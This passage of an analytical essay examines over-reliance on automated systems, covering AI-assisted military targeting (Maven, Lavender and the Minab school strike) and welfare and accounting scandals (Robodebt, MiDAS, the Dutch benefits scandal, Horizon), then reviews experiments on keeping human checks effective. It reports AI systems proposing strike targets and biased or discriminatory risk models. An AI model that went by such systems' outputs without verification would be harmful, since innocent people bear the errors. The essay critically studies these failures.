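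The Los Angeles Times later reported why the data was out of date, in an investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database planners use to develop targets. The military reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database entry, and commanders never received the analyst's information.

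The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years late. Congress's audit office described long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The changes were visible from above. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019 and probably showed the play area. Newer images might have helped, but someone would still have had to look at them and ask what the building was for.

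This is institutional over-reliance, whether or not AI was involved. A reviewer who consulted only that database could not have found the error, just as an Estonian official cannot find one by checking a refusal against the register that caused it.

### What the official inquiries have found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran issued the most recent official finding on 17 September 2026. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, and that neither a stray missile nor damage from an attack on the compound explained the destruction. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

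Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the campaigning website Antiwar.com, is easy to misread because it begins with the finding that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. Further down, it quotes the mission's view that the Americans acted recklessly because they failed to verify what the building was, and that this went "beyond mere negligence". The mission also noted that civil society organisations considered failures of verification, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation. Its findings therefore fit the leaked account of the database, in which the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the people who aimed them had it wrongly classified. The dispute is over how much blame they deserve for failing to check.

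The Pentagon's own investigation should contain much better evidence, but the Pentagon has not released the findings. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. According to the CNN report on KEYT, investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official attributed the delay since then to failures going back years and involving several layers of possible mistakes. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

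### Did AI choose the school?

Nobody has publicly settled whether software put the school on the target list. The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System throughout the campaign. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the system. He said Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to Stanley, it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack and with what munitions.

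Earlier press reports, cited by The Decoder, said that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg reporting, Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that human commanders decide on every strike.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because a program can suggest a target that a commander then selects, just as software can draft a refusal that an official signs. The important questions are whether Maven suggested this building and whether the person who approved the target looked at anything besides the database entry.

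In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited unnamed sources who said people were responsible, and it called the early speculation about AI wrong. Crootof also blames the Pentagon. She places Minab alongside a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces therefore made such mistakes before Maven had its present role. But that history does not rule out that AI contributed in 2026, and Semafor's sources spoke weeks before the investigators submitted their findings.

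The reported failure at Minab concerned what a building was used for. The military already knew its location, so Maven's accuracy at identifying objects, which critics sometimes point to, has little bearing on the case. The accuracy figures are also old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% for human analysts.

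The extent of human review is just as unclear. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war began. American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", an optional check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate, but no public account establishes whether anyone vetted the school. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Maven project, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and recalled that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

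The pace of the campaign suggests that reviews were hasty but does not prove it. One team working through 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. But several teams can work at once, and they can start months before a war. Reviewers might have spent a long time on the school but relied on the wrong record.

CENTCOM has responded by using more AI. With Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office, it has made dozens of changes that allow Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. It has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing old targets. Maven may be good at checking records kept by people, because it can compare them with independent sources, such as a map that shows a school, while a second officer would only reread the same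 database entry. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an analyst has to act on each flag, and too many flags will bring back the approval fatigue that worries critics of AI agents.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in Israel's war in Gaza. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said that about one in ten of the system's identifications was known to be wrong.

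At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 of them would be errors. Confirming the target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civil servant whose phone or contacts resembled a fighter's. However carefully the officer carried it out, this check would have almost no chance of detecting most wrongly marked men.

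The Israeli army denied the account, saying it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who might be a terrorist. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Such a rule could exist even if some officers spent 20 seconds on a review. Equally, six people's recollections cannot establish how an entire army worked. Strike files that recorded how long each review lasted, what the analyst opened and how many names they rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

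### The errors that operators caught

Investigators can reconstruct a failure in more detail than an experiment could reproduce, down to a radio still in transit or a note in the wrong database. But they know the outcome, which can make a warning seem more obvious than it was to people handling thousands of others. Investigations also usually begin because somebody has died, so no board of inquiry meets when a Patriot crew doubts a warning, waits, and sees that the supposed missile is a jet.

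Suppose that Patriot computers labelled 20 friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003 and that crews held their fire 18 times. The crews would then have caught 90% of the errors, and an automatic system would have shot down 18 more aircraft. If the computers mislabelled only the two aircraft that the batteries destroyed, the crews caught none. Both cases would leave the same wreckage and lead to the same inquiries. To tell them apart, the Army would have to record every warning on which a crew declined to fire and establish afterwards what the object had been.

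The Minab investigation has the same gap, since it concerns one wrong entry in a database that supplied many targets. The Pentagon could check a random sample of the other entries against recent images. The Decoder reports that the Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days of the war. If one entry in 200 was as badly out of date as the school's, about 15 of those targets were not what the database listed.

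## Inquiries into public systems whose output went unchecked

The Pentagon is withholding its Minab report, but several governments have had to explain publicly how computer output led to accusations against thousands of innocent people. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's preface. An inquiry with the power to gather such evidence can find out what officials knew about a system's errors and how they responded to warnings.

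### Robodebt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings reduce their payment for that fortnight. The Department of Human Services could compare these reports with the annual earnings recorded by the tax office. A mismatch could mean that the person had hidden some income or that the two records covered different periods. Compliance officers used to investigate some of the mismatches and could ask employers for payroll records to resolve them.

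The government proposed the new scheme as a 2015 budget measure, piloted it that year and expanded it in later budgets, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The department now left recipients to explain any mismatch. If a recipient did not supply better figures, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. The software then automatically raised a debt if this figure differed from what the person had reported, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

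Suppose a waiter earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a fortnightly benefit of A$550, correctly reporting no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The rates are invented, but the method is the department's.

| | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
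| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,300 |

The waiter received the A$7,150 he was entitled to, and the department would demand A$5,850 of it back. The tax office's figure and his own report are both correct. The false debt comes entirely from averaging, which spreads his wages over months when he had none. Averaging is reliable for people who earn about the same every fortnight, but people who need income support often have casual or interrupted work.

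The waiter would have to produce payslips to clear himself. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in late 2016 might need payslips from six years earlier. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

Lawyers warned against averaging before the scheme began. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, obtained legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. In January 2015, however, that department told its own minister in a brief that averaging might require a change in the law.

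More warnings followed once the notices went out. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and oversight agencies held several inquiries. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the department did not appeal against them, so the department could cancel one person's debt and keep averaging everybody else's income. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019.

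The Royal Commission called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. When discussing the removal of staff checks, the commission found that the software was extremely rigid and followed fixed rules, with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission wanted future systems to have "human agency" at their centre. The commission also recommended giving people a clear way to have decisions reviewed and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

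The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the message as "There should have been a human in the loop". A human would have helped only if free to look for other evidence. A compliance officer doing the work the department gave up could have telephoned the café and learned when the waiter worked there, but an officer instructed to divide by 26 would have calculated the same A$5,850.

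### MiDAS

Until October 2013, staff at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency decided whether a claimant had committed fraud. The state then introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which, according to Bridge Michigan, was built to find fraud and operate without human oversight. An agency spokeswoman told Northern Express that the aim was to free up resources to help people who qualified for benefits.

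MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports and sent questionnaires to claimants' online accounts. Many people had stopped using those accounts when their benefits ended, and the system could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. Fraud requires intent to deceive, which a missing answer or a mismatch between two records cannot establish.

The state later reviewed the findings and counted those MiDAS had made alone separately from those with some staff involvement. The counts come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

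| | System alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93.5% | 47.5% |

If both groups had started with the same mix of cases, staff would have caught far more than half of the wrong fraud findings, even though the error rate was only about halved. Of every 1,000 cases MiDAS decided alone, about 65 were really fraud and 935 were not. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 47.5% without losing any real fraud, staff would have had to clear all but 59 of the 935 innocent people, or 94% of them.

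Staff were involved in about 28,000 fraud findings. If real fraud had been equally common in the cases staff handled and the cases MiDAS decided alone, staff would have had to examine some 225,000 suspected cases to reach that many findings, ten times as many as MiDAS decided alone. It is more likely that the two groups of cases differed from the start.

The cases MiDAS decided alone might have differed from those involving staff for several reasons. If staff tended to handle cases in which claimants had answered the questionnaire, the system alone would have decided more of the cases in which an innocent person had never seen it. According to Government Technology, MiDAS also decided cases dating back to 2007, and a consultant's report found that old cases were more complicated, partly because they contained data converted from earlier systems. When the state published its count, it had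 reviewed only about half of the cases with staff involvement, and "some involvement" could mean anything from a proper investigation to a mouse click.

We therefore can't infer from the comparison how many errors staff prevented. Still, the human check performed badly, since 47.5% of the accusations that staff handled were false. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over the quarter. Averaging makes a person who worked for six weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other seven look like someone who worked throughout and lied about it. Michigan had made the same mistake as Australia, even with staff involved.

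Appeals should have exposed the problem early. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in February 2016 the state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified many of the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. They would certainly have noticed the errors, and the agency had already removed the official who might have caught them.

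Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in August 2015. Congressman Sander Levin, quoted in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), pressed for a full review and said that running a fully automated system had violated federal law. By early 2017 the agency was reviewing about 50,000 cases affecting 40,000 residents, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017). Staff now had to review every accusation of fraud. Even so, a lawyer told Bridge Michigan in *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) that people called him every day with problems like the old ones. His callers are not a representative sample, but their complaints give reason to doubt that compulsory review had solved everything.

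### Dutch childcare benefits

Staff stayed involved throughout the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made civil servants wary of the algorithm in the school-board experiment. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checked whether they were entitled to it. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation for a family's high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the Dutch data protection authority later judged the use of this input unlawful and discriminatory.

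An official who opened such a file knew only that the computer had flagged the family as suspicious. She then applied the tax authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare bill could lose the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €9,000 and could not account for €300 of its own share might have to repay all €9,000. Investigators also treated the customers of suspect childcare agencies as a group, on the working assumption that 80% of them were cheating.

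A more accurate model would have spared some families an investigation, and removing the citizenship question might have spread the investigations more fairly. Neither change would have helped a family with a missing receipt once an official had opened its file.

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. They could cite the country's highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, officials, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the next month.

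### Horizon

Before the Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999, many of the subpostmasters who ran its branches kept their accounts on paper. If the cash did not match the books, they could check their own entries. Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, recorded the transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. Subpostmasters had to cover any shortfall, but they could not see enough of the system to tell whether the shortfall was real.

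The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The inquiry found that bugs in Legacy Horizon, the original version of the Horizon computer system, could produce losses or gains that its *Introduction* describes as "illusory rather than real". Senior and junior Post Office employees knew this, or at least should have known it. Yet for as long as the Post Office used Legacy Horizon, it "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

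The Post Office replaced Legacy Horizon in 2010, but some employees knew of problems with the new version too, according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors wrongfully pursued more than 900 subpostmasters, according to BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing. The BBC reports that at least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide, and that ten of them had attempted it.

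Many people could have questioned Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Auditors visited branches, investigators interviewed subpostmasters, lawyers decided whether to prosecute, and magistrates or juries heard many of the cases. But nearly all of them started from the same Horizon figures, and the people who knew about the bugs worked for the organisations that wanted those figures believed. The first volume of the public inquiry's report deals mainly with the victims and their compensation, so its finding about what employees knew is not a full account of who concealed what.

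### The presumption that a computer worked

English law made it easier to convict subpostmasters because courts presume that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the burden of challenging the computer therefore often falls on the party who knows least about it. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* adds that the evidence needed is usually available only to someone with access to the system. Subpostmasters could see a suspicious total on a screen, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of bugs.

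Under an earlier, stricter rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could use a computer-produced document only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that most computer errors came from people entering wrong data, which the section did not address, and that examining how complex systems worked was becoming impractical. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the older common-law presumption about mechanical devices then applied to computers too.

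Section 69 might not have protected the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills, holding that a witness need not be a computer expert. A Post Office manager who trusted Horizon could probably have vouched for it in the same way. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of researchers on AI in criminal justice, told the government that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated.

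Computers usually work, but the presumption that they do is less reliable in prosecutions, because prosecutors pick branches with shortfalls. Errors are concentrated in those branches, just as false labels were concentrated among the "missiles" on a Patriot battery's screen. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the computer wrongly shows a serious shortfall once in 10,000 balances. It is right 99.99% of the time but still produces 52 false shortfalls a year. If 50 subpostmasters a year steal, about half of the suspects are innocent. Over the 17 years from 1999 to 2015, such a computer would have produced nearly 900 false cases.

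The Ministry of Justice called for evidence on the rule from January to April 2025. In February 2026, during the House of Lords debate on the Victims and Courts Bill, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69. The legal reform charity JUSTICE supported her in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing Horizon and the prospect of deepfakes in court. In March she proposed a more flexible version, set out in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). This version would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

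This version answered the main practical objection to section 69, that prosecutors would have to prove the soundness of every till and breathalyser. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described stricter rules in France, Germany and India. He said criminal courts in those countries still functioned. Westminster Brief's *Victims Courts Bill* records another peer asking how someone who suspects a glitch could prove it without proper access to the system. Abolishing the presumption would not by itself give a defendant that access.

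Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and the bill became law without it. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its worry about "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to establish in every case that a computer worked. The draft concerned sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which govern business records and computer output that depends on information a person has supplied.

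The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. The presumption therefore remained in place after the year's main attempts at reform. The Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record members agreeing that they had no power to decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. By the same reasoning, they could make prosecutors disclose more about a computer but probably could not abolish a common-law presumption. Lord Arbuthnot also asked whether civil procedure would change, which matters because the Post Office sued subpostmasters as well as prosecuting them.

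The Post Office is defending convictions based on Capture, a program that some branches used before Horizon. Capture ran from floppy disks, and Lord Beamish told the Lords that it was faulty. The government has agreed to compensate its victims, but in June 2026 the Post Office was still opposing an appeal against a Capture conviction, according to *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026).

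### Complacency and other explanations

Complacency is a poor explanation of how Robodebt began. People become complacent after a machine has worked well for some time, but government lawyers had advised against income averaging before the first notice went out. Nor does complacency explain why the scheme continued. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people resume checking a machine after they see it fail. Robodebt's failures were public by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years.

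The hope of saving money explains more. Suppose it costs A$300 to investigate a mismatch properly, and a real debt averages A$2,000. An agency that recovers only real debts breaks even if 15% of its investigations find one, so it has reason to choose its cases carefully. If it sends automatic letters at A$5 each instead, it breaks even when one in 400 is right. And if people pay debts they don't owe because they can't find their payslips, the agency also makes money from wrong letters. A manager with a savings target could be fully alert to the errors and still decide to send the letters. The Royal Commission's preface describes public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers seeking savings, and dishonesty that concealed the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

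A lawyer suing Michigan made a similar accusation, telling the Guardian that the state was "balancing the books on the backs of Michigan's poorest and jobless" (the AI Incident Database has a copy of the article). As the state's opponent in court, he may have been partisan. The agency said it wanted to save staff time, which would explain the same decision even if it had no wish to profit from false accusations.

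MiDAS is nevertheless the best example of institutional over-reliance. For 22 months, the agency accused people of fraud without an adequate way to check whether they had committed it. Checking would have taken little effort. If a manager had picked 20 automatic findings at random and had someone investigate them, about 19 would have turned out to be wrong.

In Australia and the Netherlands, the rules themselves did much of the harm. More vigilant staff would have applied averaging or the all-or-nothing rule more consistently, which would not have helped the waiter or the family with a missing receipt. The missing human check was at a higher level, where a lawyer or minister should have asked whether the rule was lawful and fair before anyone programmed or enforced it.

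In the Horizon case, the courts relied too much on the computer, because the legal presumption that it was working properly let them accept its figures without adequate means of testing them. An employee who knew that the losses could be illusory, and said otherwise, was concealing a fault rather than relying too much on the computer. Such concealment would have achieved far less if prosecutors had routinely had to disclose the records of bugs.

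All four systems left people to prove their innocence with evidence they often did not have. This made the injustice worse and hid the errors from managers. Subpostmasters used their savings to cover imaginary losses and welfare recipients took out loans to repay false debts, and these payments could be mistaken for admissions that the computer had been right.

In these cases, removing staff did harm mainly by letting an agency issue hundreds of thousands of accusations with little work, while nobody was in a position to notice that they were false. The inquiries give little support to the idea that staff simply grew careless once a computer took over. However, like the military investigations, they cover only systems that failed.

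### Automatic decisions that work in Sweden

The audit of Sweden's automated decisions is useful because no scandal prompted it. The Swedish National Audit Office found 112 automated decision processes at the 13 agencies it surveyed. Three of these agencies, which handle social insurance, tax and transport, made 80% of the automated decisions.

The agencies worked systematically to make sure their software functioned correctly. They built checks into the online forms and the software, and had caseworkers examine selected cases. The weaknesses were mostly in the caseworkers' part of the process. Checks on cases with a high risk of fraud or error were inadequate, and staff did not always treat equivalent cases alike. The auditors recommended that the transport agency consider automating the handling of learner drivers' permits further.

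Automated decisions can work well for income tax. Sweden taxes income by the year, so an employer's yearly total is the figure the law requires. Robodebt used the same sort of total to assess welfare entitlements that depended on fortnightly income. Swedish taxpayers can also see and correct the tax agency's figures before it decides, while the events are recent and the papers are at hand. Applicants for parental benefit or a learner's permit are waiting for an answer, so they will probably notice a wrong refusal and complain. A former welfare recipient who gets a demand for a debt from six years ago is in a much weaker position to get an error corrected.

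These decisions are quick, cheap and consistent, but the agencies checked too few of them for anyone to know how many are wrong. The auditors recommended that the agencies monitor the automated decisions and improve their checks on risky cases, rather than have an official approve each one.

Sweden's social insurance agency used an AI risk profile to select benefit claims for investigation, but has since suspended it. According to Computer Weekly, the country's privacy regulator says the agency has no current plans to bring the profile back.

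## Experiments on ways to keep the human check effective

Even if an agency follows the Swedish auditors' advice and improves its checks on risky cases, its officials still have to find the errors in those cases. Researchers have tried changing when people see the machine's answer, how much of it they see, how they are trained and who else looks at the case. Most of these changes take staff time, and some lead people to reject more of the machine's correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones.

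### Two separate judgements and a tiebreaker

Normally, software gives advice and an official decides whether to take it. In a "hybrid confirmation tree", the official judges the case without seeing the software's answer. If the two answers match, the office accepts that answer. If they differ, a second official judges the case afresh, and her answer is final.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this procedure with ordinary advice, using ten datasets from earlier experiments. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting false headlines and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. The team used answers people had given without AI to calculate what every possible pair of people would have decided under the procedure. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

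The table applies the averages from these data to ten benefit claims and rounds the number of claims in each row. The last two columns show how many claims the office would get right on average.

| Claims | First official alone | Software | Right with the tree | Right with ordinary advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Right | Right | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | 1.4 | 0.7 |
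| 1 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All 10 | 7 right | 8 right | 7.9 | 7.5 |

The official and the software agree on seven of the ten claims. Both are wrong about one of those seven, and nobody looks at it again. They disagree on the other three, and the software is right about two of them. With ordinary advice, people usually stick to their first answer and accept correct advice only 34% of the time. A second official who judges the claim afresh reaches the software's correct answer 71% of the time.

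The tree gets more claims right than ordinary advice because it overrules the software less. It corrects about 0.5 of the software's two errors, compared with 0.8 under ordinary advice, but it makes only 0.6 of the eight correct decisions wrong, compared with 1.3. An agency that mainly wants to catch the software's errors might therefore prefer ordinary advice. The tree also gets no more claims right than the eight the software would get right alone.

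In theory, the tree should beat the software here. Let h be the chance that an official is right and a the chance that the software is. If their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

The terms cover three cases: the first official and the software are both right, both officials are right and the software is wrong, or only the first official is wrong. With h = 0.7 and a = 0.8, the result is 0.83, meaning 83% of claims are decided correctly. Accuracy is lower in the real data because some cases are hard for everyone. When the software wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person was right only 47% of the time.

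Even with independent errors, the tree beats the software alone only if

(h / (1 − h))² > a / (1 − a)

If software gets 2% of claims wrong, officials who are right less than 87.5% of the time would make the results worse, however carefully the office kept their judgements separate.

The tree looks better when the alternative is a panel of people. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared it with a majority vote of three people on six data sets. The tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. People tend to share mistakes with each other more often than with a machine, so replacing one panel member with software adds a more independent vote.

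However, the tree takes more staff time than ordinary advice. The second person had to settle between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. If officials disagreed with the software on a third of 100,000 claims, tiebreaks of three minutes each would add up to nearly 1,700 hours. The first official also has to work through every claim instead of confirming a draft, which loses much of the time the software was meant to save.

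An office could limit the cost by using its most accurate people only as tiebreakers. In the data, the least accurate third of people did 17 percentage points better under the tree than with ordinary advice when someone from the most accurate third broke the ties. When the tiebreaker was as inaccurate as they were, they did about one point worse than with ordinary advice.

The results of these studies are calculated from decisions people made for other experiments, so nobody actually worked under the tree. A real official might take less care if she knew a colleague would settle any disagreement. The tree also can't help our dismissed worker in Estonia, because the official and the software would both read "resigned" in the register and agree.

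### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to show them the evidence a machine has gathered but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. If 45 of 50 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 90%.

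The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the majority vote of online workers was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers did better (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

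The team then showed different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output on the uncertain sentences. Of these, only a list of search results with quotations from the most relevant pages significantly improved the workers' accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as without help.

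Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Adding a confidence score did not solve the problem, even though the scores were fairly accurate and the workers had read warnings that the AI could be wrong. Another group saw an AI-written argument for each verdict, which neither helped nor misled them.

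Combining the two methods worked best. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and workers with evidence decided the rest by majority vote, 91.3% of the answers were right, but this took around five people per uncertain sentence. With one person per sentence, the figures imply accuracy would have been just under 90%.

In a later round, workers from the same pool had become better at the task, and showing them evidence no longer helped significantly. Showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. An agency that tests a screen design on new staff should therefore test it again once those staff have more experience.

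Hiding the recommendation can also keep an AI's bias out of a decision. In an experiment in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of recommending an action, their decisions stayed as unbiased as those made without AI.

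### Making people think before they see the answer

"Cognitive forcing" means designing a task so that people have to stop and think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pause to consider another diagnosis, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an influential early test with AI advice, asked 199 online workers to look at photographs of meals, find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the correct ingredient 75% of the time.

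Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. It combines the three forcing designs, whose results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
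| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly, but people who had no AI still did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Following the AI every time would have given 75% accuracy overall, higher than any of the three arrangements.

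People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an office that lets staff choose their own design may end up with the least effective one. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. A 30-second wait also adds more than 800 hours of work over 100,000 decisions.

Later results are mixed. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. They were less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they were given only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest.

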